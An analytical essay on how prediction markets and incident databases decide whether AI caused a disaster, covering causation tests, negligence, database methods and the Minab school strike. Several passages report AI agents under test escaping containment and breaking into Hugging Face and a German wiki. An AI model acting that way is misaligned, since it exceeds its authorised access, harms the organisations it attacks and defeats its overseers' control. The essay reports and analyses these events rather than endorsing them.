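Suppose the AI system that runs a chemical plant shuts off the cooling by mistake at the same moment that a worn-out pump fails. Either fault alone would have caused an explosion, so removing just one would not have prevented it. The but-for test therefore wrongly implies that neither fault caused the explosion.

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each enough to produce it alone. The Minnesota Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1920, in a case where a fire from a railway engine had merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The railway argued that the other fire might have destroyed the property anyway. The court held that the railway could still be liable if its fire had been a substantial factor in the damage.

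A similar problem arises when a backup cause would have produced the same result if the first cause had not. Suppose an AI system selects the wrong building for a strike, and an analyst with the same out-of-date file would have selected it an hour later. The AI's choice led to the strike, but the people in the building would have died that day without it, so the choice fails the but-for test. Lewis' solution was to trace a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The launch depended on the order, and the order depended on the AI's choice, so the choice caused the strike.

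Describing the event more precisely would let the simple test count the AI as a cause, but the test would then also count anything else that changed the timing. The strike at ten o'clock would not have happened without the AI, even if another would have happened at eleven. By the same reasoning, a traffic jam that delayed the strike until ten by making an officer late for work would also be a cause.

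The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and later Richard Wright developed a better fix. Under their approach, the AI's error is a cause if some set of conditions that were actually present was enough to produce the event, but would not have been enough without the error. At the plant, the AI's error and the hot reactor were together enough to produce the explosion, and the hot reactor alone was not. The same is true of the pump's failure and the hot reactor, so the error and the pump's failure both caused the explosion.

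This test counts far too many things as causes. The reactor would not have been hot without its electricity supply, so by this standard whoever supplied the electricity also helped to cause the explosion. Question writers often use words like "primary" and "direct" to select the important causes, but people disagree about how to apply those words.

#### Causes that only raise the odds

AI may often make a disaster more likely without being necessary for it. Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds 5% of the time without a chatbot's help and 9% with it. If 100 groups try it with a chatbot, about nine will succeed, compared with about five otherwise. The chatbot's help accounts for about four of the nine successes, but nobody can tell which ones.

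For any one successful attack, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the chance of success with the chatbot and p₀ is the chance without it. The formula assumes that the chatbot never ruins an attack that would otherwise have worked. Here it gives (0.09 − 0.05) / 0.09, or about 44%. A resolver who applied the but-for test to each attack and required it to be more likely than not would answer no all nine times, even though the chatbot had made about four of the attacks possible.

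The result goes above 50% only when the AI more than doubles the chance of success. Some American courts have used the same doubling rule in cases about toxic chemicals, where an illness can also have other causes. The rule is reasonable for deciding one case at a time, but it can hide a large total effect across many cases.

Some philosophers, including Patrick Suppes, have defined causes by whether they make an event more likely. This definition accounts better for the chatbot's overall effect, but it can be wrong about a particular attack. A chatbot's advice might have improved a group's chances of success even though the group ignored it on the day and used another method.

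Metaculus has a question about AI reducing the human population to fewer than 5,000 people. According to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, it covers events that would not have happened, or would have been "extremely unlikely", but for "the substantial involvement of AI within one year prior to the event". Including "extremely unlikely" is sensible because it avoids requiring certainty about what would have happened without AI.

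Taken literally, though, this criterion barely tests AI's contribution. The near-extinction of humanity is extremely unlikely in any given year without AI, so almost any such event with substantial AI involvement would qualify, even if AI had hardly changed the odds. A better criterion would require that AI at least doubled the chance of the event. The one-year limit could also exclude a clear case of AI causation. If an AI designed a virus and a terrorist released it two years later, the event would qualify only if AI had also been substantially involved in the final year.

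Another approach is to ask whether people attribute a disaster to AI, rather than whether AI caused it. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus forecasters whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" before 2025. A resolver can check this without working out what would have happened otherwise. But a popular, false story about AI could make the answer yes.

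### Human negligence

There is a case for the Metaculus exclusion for negligence. If a hospital lets an experimental AI set drug doses against its developer's instructions, nobody checks the doses, and patients die, most people would blame the hospital. Counting the deaths as an AI disaster could make AI look less reliable than it is and let the hospital's managers avoid blame.

The exclusion could rule out almost every real accident. Serious accidents usually have several causes, and investigators who look for a human mistake can nearly always find one. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the software had never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, but they gave the probable cause as the failure of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, to watch the road. A disaster that killed 1,000 people in the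 same way would probably fail the Metaculus test.

Combining this exclusion with a requirement for unexpected behaviour makes the test even stricter. If the operators knew that the AI might fail in a certain way, the failure was not really unexpected, and they may have been negligent to rely on the system. If they didn't know, someone can argue that they should have tested it better. That leaves only failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or caught. The rules of Manifold's market on a rogue AI that kills a million people come close to this standard. They require the AI's actions to be "not reasonably predictable by its operators" and exclude incidents where the operators knew about the risks and ignored them.

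As researchers document more ways that AI systems fail, fewer failures will be unexpected. A forecasting question that counts only unexpected failures could therefore become harder to resolve as yes, even if AI kills more people.

Safety engineers do not usually require an accident to be unexpected. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) quotes a definition by Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, in which an accident is undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". Car crashes, for example, are accidents even though everyone knows that they will happen.

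Eterevsky took a much broader view than Metaculus. When a trader asked him about a case where humans had skipped the regular checks on the AI that their contract required, he called it "a clear YES", provided that the incident resulted from unintended actions by a sufficiently general AI. He therefore seems to blame the AI when nobody checked its work, but he hesitates when someone looked at its code and approved it. Carlini makes the same distinction with his bridges. It is a little odd that an incident counts as an "AI disaster" if the company skipped its checks but as human error if the company checked and missed the problem.

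The creator of the 2025 incidents market also had trouble deciding which accidents to count as caused by AI. The market's rules exclude accidents caused by an operator, pilot, driver or user. When a trader mentioned a warehouse robot that had crushed a man, reportedly because its sensors misidentified him as a box, the creator replied that someone had probably been doing something wrong, but that a similar accident should still count.

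Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040* requires that AI be "the main cause". The AI must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement, and following the orders of an authorised human does not count. The creator was asked about a laboratory that used AI to design a bioweapon and then started a pandemic, and had not decided how to treat that case. An obvious human blunder or a poor safety record at the laboratory would count against blaming AI, while it would count in favour if the AI's work explained why the virus was so infectious and deadly. These factors are sensible, but a trader can't tell how the creator would weigh them.

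Part of the dispute comes from treating human negligence and AI causation as alternatives. Legal scholars who write about negligence are mostly trying to decide which people should be held responsible. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as a standard for companies that develop and release large general-purpose AI models. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues for looking at how responsibly each actor behaved, given what they knew about the AI system's tendencies. On either approach, a company could be negligent because it released an AI system that went on to kill people, so finding the company at fault would not rule out its AI as a cause.

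A better rule would count events in which both the AI and the people around it failed. The 1,000-deaths market comes close to this, since its wording excludes only deaths attributed solely to human error or to other equipment. To avoid blaming AI for everything careless people do with it, a resolver could ask whether the same carelessness would have killed people if a competent human had been doing the AI's job. The AI made a real difference if the hospital's doses would have been safe with an ordinary pharmacist and no extra checks, but the deaths are mainly the hospital's doing if it would have ignored the pharmacist's warnings too.

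A narrower rule that excludes disasters at reckless companies still makes sense for judging whether careful people can keep AI under control, because those disasters are weak evidence on that question. But the same rule would leave many relevant deaths out of an estimate of how many people AI will kill.

### What counts as an AI system

All these tests also need a definition of AI, and some question writers give a very broad one. Carlini calls AI "a terrible word" and uses it to mean something like machine learning, or "computers that try to solve tasks humans can". His "AI system" can use the internet, run programs and take any other action, as long as it receives no human input. This may help explain his treatment of the two bridges, because an engineer's corrections to a design are human input.

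Eterevsky requires a "sufficiently advanced AI model". He excludes traditional software bugs and simple machine-learning models with a narrow purpose, such as reading text from images or recognising speech. *Probability of AI caused disaster* states this rule backwards, as a requirement that the AI be a narrow-purpose model.

The rule also fits awkwardly with some of Eterevsky's own examples. He would count an unintended strike by military hardware under AI control, but much military AI does a narrow job, such as recognising vehicles in video. One commenter on the Manifold market about the first model accused of 100 deaths thought the answer might already be yes because of military drones. The drones appeared to use YOLOv8, an image-recognition model, and the commenter reckoned they would have killed 300 people if even 10% had hit a target. YOLOv8 looks a lot like the narrow models Eterevsky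 excludes. He may have meant a more general system that directs the whole weapon, but the market does not specify how general it must be.

With older automated systems, it can be unclear whether the software counts as AI. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which crashed, killing 346 people. A commenter on *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?* asked how much AI a similar system would need before a crash counted as an AI disaster. The person who drafted the forecasting question could find no mention of MCAS using machine learning and didn't feel able to judge a borderline case.

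The commenter then suggested a more useful distinction. In some accidents, the AI needs to be trustworthy and unexpectedly isn't. In others, the AI works reasonably well, but people have built it into a larger system that uses it badly. Checking whether a plane contains AI would not separate the two.

Under the rule for autonomous equipment in Manifold's 2025 incidents market, an incident counts only if the equipment uses machine learning and the machine learning is the reason for the incident. Suppose a future airliner uses a small neural network to read its sensors. A crash would count if the network misread the sensors and ordinary software responded as its programmers intended, but not if the network read them correctly and the software then pushed the nose down.

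## Who decides that AI was responsible, and on what evidence

After a plane crash, investigators can usually find out whether a neural network misread the sensors, because the plane carries a flight recorder and the law lets them examine it. In many other fields, the only good record of what an AI system did belongs to the company that runs it, which may not have kept the record or may not want to share it.

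AI's actual role in a disaster can differ from the role people attribute to it. Suppose a hospital's AI system sets dangerous drug doses for a month, and the hospital deletes its logs before anyone notices the deaths. Nobody can then show that the AI caused them. If a nurse had typed in the wrong doses instead, the hospital might find it convenient to blame the software, and newspapers might repeat the claim for months before anyone checked it.

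Sometimes attribution depends on whether the responsible party comes forward. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. It knew an AI agent had done it but, according to ElcomSoft, a security software company, could not yet tell whose agent it was or what model powered it. OpenAI disclosed both five days later, which a criminal gang running the same agent would have had no reason to do.

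### What each kind of evidence can establish

An accident inquiry usually provides the best evidence, because investigators can examine the equipment, question witnesses and publish their reasoning. But inquiries are slow. The American inquiry into the 2018 Uber crash took 20 months. Investigators also tend to list several causes, because they want to prevent the next accident, so their findings may not show whether AI was the "primary" cause.

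Courts can force a company to hand over documents, and each side has a reason to attack the other's evidence. But a court decides whether a person or company is liable, and most civil cases settle before a ruling. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to state a court's formal finding directly, but keep calling wrongdoing "alleged" after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. A forecasting question that requires a court finding might never get one, even if the company has paid every victim.

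Companies often know the most about what their own systems did. Atherton and McGregor treat an organisation's statement as good evidence of what it said or did, but warn that the organisation may protect itself when describing who was responsible. They note that journalists can be more independent but may have only partial access or rely on anonymous sources. Even ten newspaper reports may not corroborate each other, because they may all repeat the same official's claim.

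Incident databases mostly collect these other kinds of evidence, so they add little independent support. Manifold's market on a loss of control lists the AI Incident Database and the MIT AI Incident Tracker among its resolution sources, alongside court documents and news reports. The tracker gets its incidents from the database, which gets many of them from the news. A single mistaken article could therefore appear in three of the market's sources.

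### How the databases choose incidents

Anyone can submit an article or document to the AI Incident Database, and a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident. Atherton and McGregor's guide requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, actual harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essential facts.

Under the database's relaxed but-for test, AI counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have occurred "in substantially the same way" without it, even if AI was not the main cause. The harm threshold is also low. A court filing that a lawyer had to correct or an unjustified account suspension can qualify, but a chatbot outage that merely annoys people does not.

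An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. A case where a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice counts. A robot that detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down usually doesn't count, because its own safeguard prevented the harm.

The editors record allegations without ruling on them, so the database can help find possible AI disasters but can't confirm them. The same caution applies to growth figures, such as the 56.4% rise in "documented AI safety incidents" between 2023 and 2024 cited in the loss-of-control market's background notes. If that figure counts database entries, it includes many events about as serious as a bad court filing.

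Editors of the AI Incident Database try to keep one record per event, and they attach later articles, lawsuits and official responses to it. In 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). But an editor can create one record for a coordinated campaign and another for a notable event within it, so the number of incidents is not strictly the number of separate events.

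The OECD's monitor relies on language models instead of editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the process:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards groups that seem to have nothing to do with AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
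3. The models then classify each article separately, and the commonest label wins.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and severity information from three articles.
5. Software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event matches any of them.

If one article reports that an AI system injured someone and two others discuss what such systems might do in future, the third step could label the event a hazard rather than an incident. Nobody at the OECD checks the articles for accuracy. The monitor's output is also uncertain, as it is given on the same page as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

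The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, but big stories stay in the news for much longer. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

### One breach, twelve entries

The monitor has at least twelve entries on the Hugging Face breach. The AI Incident Database covers it in a single record, *Incident 1604*, with twelve reports attached.

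The earliest dated entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is from 20 July, before anyone had publicly named OpenAI. When OpenAI came forward the next day, the monitor added OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) as a separate incident. Two more entries followed on 28 July. In August, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) recorded OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work as another incident. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the pause would count as a response to the original incident.

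About eight of the twelve are mainly about the same breach, but not all twelve are duplicates. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also covers models from Meta and Anthropic, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) adds an attack on a different website.

The entries also contradict one another. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* dates the attack to 11–13 July, while OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* dates it to 22 July, two days after the monitor first listed it. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) contradicts itself, since its summary describes disruption at Hugging Face but the explanation below says that no harm has occurred and labels the event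 a hazard.

This makes the monitor's totals a poor measure of how often AI causes harm. Dividing them by a standard correction wouldn't help, because a famous breach may get twelve entries while an obscure fatal accident gets one or none. Duplicates would especially distort a running total of deaths. If an accident that killed 100 people had twelve entries, adding up the deaths would give 1,200, enough to pass a threshold of 1,000.

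An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, uses the data more cautiously. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage over time, which is much closer to what the monitor measures.

### How far experts agree on severity

The OECD's severity labels are not very informative. On the first two dated entries for the Hugging Face breach, the severity field reads only "AI incident", which repeats the classification. The explanation for the second entry also calls the breach a disruption of critical infrastructure, which stretches the term, since Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.

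According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model scores the severity of each one on ten kinds of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. In the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the scores run from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool in which the model first summarises the incident and lists the harms. It then rates the harms using only structured information about them, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. His spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, which is a large error on a five-point scale.

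Human experts don't agree closely either. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, using only the reports in the database. The sample had one incident from each of seven risk categories and a second from each of the three most common. Each reviewer gave 100 severity ratings, one for each of ten kinds of harm in each incident.

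The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the gap between the two ratings, so ratings of 1 and 4 count nine times as much as ratings of 1 and 2. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

The reviewers' kappa for severity was 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair". At that level, they disagreed 69% as much as they would have by chance. They agreed more when assigning incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, with a kappa of 0.56, or "moderate".

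Two reviewers and ten incidents are not much evidence. Kappa can also be low when most ratings are identical, and most incidents probably do no harm in most of the ten categories. The result may not apply to large disasters. Mylius found that errors were more common for qualitative harms than for quantitative ones, so experts would probably agree more about a death toll than about harm to democracy.

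The study mainly compared eight language models with the consensus the reviewers reached after discussing their ratings. Several models agreed with the consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On the EU risk levels, four models did worse than chance. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five classifications they tested. However, they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them.

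The researchers conclude that automated classification can approach the reliability of expert review. That seems fair, but expert review is not very reliable for severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tells users to treat patterns in the tracker as "indicative". If a forecasting question depended on whether an incident scored a 5 for severity, forecasters would partly be predicting how a language model would score news reports of the incident.

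### Who declares the answer

On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually decides how it resolves. Eterevsky promised not to bet on his market about $1 billion of damage, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but one person still makes the hard decisions.

Manifold's *If an AI system is responsible for the deaths of >=5000 Americans* shows how much can depend on the market's creator. Traders bet on which company would be "most to blame" if this happened by the end of 2027, and have put Palantir at 17% and OpenAI at 14%. In January 2026 somebody suggested that health insurers' use of AI to deny care might already have killed enough people. The creator ruled this out, partly because it was not a discrete enough event. But the creator also agreed that a large rise in suicides could count without a discrete event if several academic studies or journalists attributed it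 to AI.

A trader then asked about someone who replaces a nuclear reactor's control program with Claude Code and causes a meltdown. The creator replied that they would probably not blame Anthropic unless Claude had suggested the idea. Both answers are reasonable, but a trader could not have worked them out from the original question.

The creator may also have left the site by the time a long market ends. Manifold's guidance lets others resolve some abandoned markets when the answer is obvious, but it often won't be obvious whether AI caused a disaster.

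Other platforms leave the decision to staff. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that Kalshi, a prediction market, has a staff member with good judgement decide whether an event meets the criteria. Metaculus relies on its administrators. Staff are less likely than a question's creator to have a personal stake, but they resolve too many questions to spend months studying one accident.

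A market's creator can instead let a commentator decide the outcome. Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* resolves according to Rob Toews's judgment of his own prediction, even if the market's creator disagrees, so traders have to guess how generous he will be.

Metaculus can also name a resolution council to judge a question, but it reserves councils for questions that might be among the 1% most impactful on the site. Councils suit questions about AI disasters because published sources may never state what would have happened without the AI, while experts can at least study the evidence and give their best judgement.

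But a council has no power to demand a company's logs. Its members may work for AI companies or have publicly predicted a disaster, and a council with one member is not very different from letting the market's creator decide. A good forecasting question would name several judges with different views and require them to publish their reasons.

### What happens to borderline events

If a disaster only partly fits the criteria, the resolver can cancel the question, resolve it to a percentage or wait for more evidence.

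Eterevsky plans to cancel the result for any year that has a borderline event but no clear one. In his example on Manifold, 2024 and 2025 resolve to no, 2026 is cancelled, and 2027 and 2028 resolve to yes. This is fair to traders who read the rules differently, but it removes the most disputed cases from forecasters' records, and such cases are likely to be common with AI.

Resolving a market to a percentage keeps some of that information. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one participant argues that a creator who thinks an event "counts as 75% YES" should resolve the market to 75%, so that a yes share pays 0.75 mana. Others considered using the market's own price as the percentage, but one objected that traders who expected this could exploit it. Manifold users say that under the current policy, a disputed market resolves to N/A unless three moderators agree unanimously.

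These rules change what a price means. Suppose traders think there is a 20% chance of a clear AI disaster, a 40% chance of a borderline one and a 40% chance of neither. The right price depends on what the resolver does with a borderline event:

| Treatment of a borderline event | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve to no | 0.2 | 20% |
| Cancel the market | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) | 33% |
| Resolve to 50% | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 | 40% |

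So one market can show twice the probability of another even though their traders agree about the future.

Waiting to resolve a question makes sense when an inquiry is likely to settle it. Metaculus can resolve a question well after its listed resolution date, and it sometimes changes a resolution, but its policy covers those that were wrong "given the information available at the time". If an inquiry finds new evidence three years later, the original answer could stand unless the question's criteria provide for a change.

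### When the question is about blame

Manifold's market on whether AI will be "blamed" for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 is mainly about attribution. It can resolve to yes on an official report from a government, regulator, court, accident investigator or major international organisation, or on an article in a major news outlet that "credibly reports such a finding". The creator or Manifold's moderators decide borderline cases on the balance of evidence.

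It is unclear whether "such a finding" means only an official conclusion reported by a newspaper, or also includes the newspaper's own investigation or perhaps an anonymous official's claim that AI was the primary cause. The looser reading makes a yes answer much more likely, because journalists can publish within days.

A credible but mistaken article could make the answer yes when AI wasn't responsible. The answer could also be no after a real AI disaster, if the evidence stayed secret. The probability of yes is

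P(yes) = P(E) × d + (1 − P(E)) × f

where E is a real AI disaster of the required size, d is the chance that somebody makes a qualifying finding in time if E happens, and f is the chance that somebody wrongly makes one if it doesn't. If E has a 40% chance, d is 60% and f is 5%, the probability of yes is 27%.

The market has stood at 73%, with only six traders. Traders have to consider how willing governments and newspapers will be to blame AI, and that willingness could change a lot by 2035. The figure is therefore not a direct estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The small number of traders and the creator's ruling that deaths from self-driving cars can be added together are further reasons not to read it that way.

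Questions about what AI caused don't fully avoid the problem, since a resolver can use only the available evidence. But the resolver can reject a bad finding on such a question, whereas a bad finding may be enough to settle a question about who blamed AI.

The deadline also matters, because the market resolves to no on 1 January 2036 if no case is on record. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, Ethiopian investigators did not publish their final report until December 2022. If an AI disaster happened in mid-2035, an inquiry of that length would finish more than three years too late. Earlier press reports might still be enough, which is one practical reason to allow them.

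Markets with short deadlines leave even less time for evidence to emerge. An incident must be publicly documented by 31 December 2026 to count in Manifold's loss-of-control market, so one that happens in late December would have only days. Even in the Hugging Face breach, a relatively quick case, OpenAI identified its models as involved ten days after the date the AI Incident Database gives for the breach, and outside researchers did not publish a technical reconstruction until 25 September, about eleven weeks after the breach. Question writers could avoid much of this problem by setting one deadline for the disaster and a later one for the finding that AI was responsible.

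### Strict wording and trusted judges

Ordinary prediction markets illustrate Alexander's complaint about people gaming resolution criteria. *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Ayatollah Khamenei would stop being Iran's Supreme Leader, which could resolve to yes if something "prevented" him "from fulfilling his duties". In principle, missing an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift could count. Thousands of markets resolve every month, so some will depend on cases like this.

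Traders have a financial reason to look for technicalities that could change a result. Users of the prediction market Polymarket can dispute a proposed result. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes "dispute hunting", in which people contest results on these grounds when others consider the matter settled.

A trader who had bet against an AI disaster could dispute the outcome on many technicalities. For example, the trader could argue that the software was too simple to be AI, that a human had approved its decision, or that two explosions on the same day were separate events.

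One solution is to write longer criteria, but these take more time to write and understand, so fewer people may read them properly. Metaculus' moderators review questions before publishing them, but a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points out that many still resolve ambiguously.

Looser wording lets a resolver ignore silly technicalities, but people then argue about the resolver's judgement instead. Wording that sounds strict can lead to the same argument. The rules of Manifold's market on AI safety incidents in 2025 used the phrase "directly and unambiguously". One trader predicted that nothing would ever qualify, and that this would "say more about the resolver than the question".

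Forecasting questions about AI disasters should probably set precise rules for the number of deaths, the deadline and the treatment of repeated failures. Deciding whether AI was the cause will still need judgement, so traders should know before they bet who the judge is and how that judge would decide a few hard cases. They should also raise any doubts early, because Metaculus demands stronger evidence from people who first complain about unclear criteria after a question has closed.

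## AI in military targeting and the Minab school strike

Of the single events that people blame on AI, the American strike on a school in Minab has the strongest claim by death toll to be a catastrophe. The argument that it was the first AI catastrophe has four premises:

1. The death toll passes the size threshold.
2. An AI system helped to select the school as a target, or failed to reject it.
3. American forces would not have hit the school without that system.
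4. A competent body has found that AI caused the deaths.

The first premise is true under most of the lower thresholds, and the second is probably true. There isn't enough public evidence to settle the third, and the fourth is false so far.

### The strike and the death toll

Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been part of the compound, but by 2016 a wall separated the two, and the school had its own entrances and a website. American missiles hit the school at about 11:20 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day there.

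Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The newspaper had also verified video of an American Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base next to the school. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that two cruise missiles had struck the school and that the school was the intended point of impact. The mistake was therefore in the choice of target, not a missile malfunction.

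Counts of the dead vary. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. The UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, and the American television station KEYT repeated those figures in July.

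All these counts are between 100 and 500, so the differences don't affect the first premise. The strike passes the thresholds of 50 and 100 deaths but falls well short of 500, 1,000 or a million. At Manifold's rate of $10 million per death, 156 deaths come to $1.56 billion, which is enough for its $1 billion market.

### Maven and Claude

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is software that combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence records and helps officers turn them into lists of targets. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 with software for recognising objects in drone footage, and it now does much more. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Harper (2026) reports over 100,000 users in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

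Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

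The press has offered three explanations for the mistake:

- **Outdated intelligence.** Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility.
- **Ignored warnings.** CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had warned users that the information about the site was old. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, describes a separate failure, in which targeting staff missed an analyst's note that the building was a school because the relevant computer systems were not connected.
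- **Over-reliance on AI.** Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.

These explanations are compatible. An old record could have put the school on the list, the warnings could have gone unread, and officers could then have trusted the list because it came from Maven.

Palantir has responded that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Neither reply contradicts the second premise, since software can work properly and still recommend the wrong building when its data is wrong.

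### Did AI help to select the school?

The best evidence that AI played a part in the strike is an investigation Bloomberg published in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the school. Maven also cut the time needed to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

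Most of the evidence against AI having caused the strike is from March. Officials told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school was on an American target list, probably because of an intelligence error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign.

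Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because its sources had seen a later stage of the review. It doesn't conflict much with the earlier reports, because a human error in a database can pass through an AI system into a target list. But all the accounts rely on anonymous sources, who may have reasons to blame the software or protect it.

It is also unclear what "recommended" means here. Maven is a large platform that includes some ordinary software, and no public account identifies which part of it produced the recommendation. At one extreme, a language model might have read the old record, rated the site as important and ranked it near the top. At the other, a database search might have returned every site with an IRGC label. AI would have contributed much only in the first case.

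The case against Claude in particular is weaker. *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter essay very hostile to AI companies, says only that Claude "may have" played a part in the strike. Claude was available within Maven, but nobody has publicly shown that it processed this target.

The other half of the premise, that AI failed to reject the target, is easier to support but less damning. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that these platforms let planners choose which data to use, and can flag old data and prompt further checks. Recent satellite images would have shown a school. The institute argues that if planners gave the system old data, they seriously misconfigured it.

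That would be more a failure by the people who set up Maven than by the system itself. If CNN's report is right, some of the software did flag the old record, and people ignored the warning. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want to add automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check might have saved the school, but the lack of one is a weak reason to say that AI caused the deaths.

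Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. These figures have limited relevance to the Minab strike because they measure how well objects are recognised in images. The reported mistake was in a written record, and it would have misled even an analyst who recognised every object correctly.

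### Would American forces have hit the school without AI?

The false record did not come from AI, which is the main reason to doubt that AI caused the strike. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, the school was reportedly on a target list because somebody had mistaken it for a military site, and it was unclear whether AI had played any part in the decision to strike. Officers preparing the attack by hand from the same records would have found the same IRGC label, on a building next to a real naval base that they were going to bomb anyway.

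Armed forces also made mistakes like this before they had such tools. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers used old maps and databases that gave the wrong location for the embassy. Lawfare compares Minab with a strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and argues that AI in the targeting process is not the real problem.

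The best reason to think that AI made a difference is that it sped up targeting. Without Maven, Central Command would have had to prepare fewer targets for the first day or start preparing them much earlier. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence on each target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies what the military already does.

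AI can cause more mistaken strikes without being less accurate than people, because it lets a force strike more targets. Suppose one target in every 1,000 is really a school or a clinic, and the AI adds no errors of its own. A force that uses AI to strike 1,000 targets should expect one such mistake, while a force that has time to prepare only 400 without AI should expect 0.4. The extra speed accounts for 60% of the faster force's expected mistakes.

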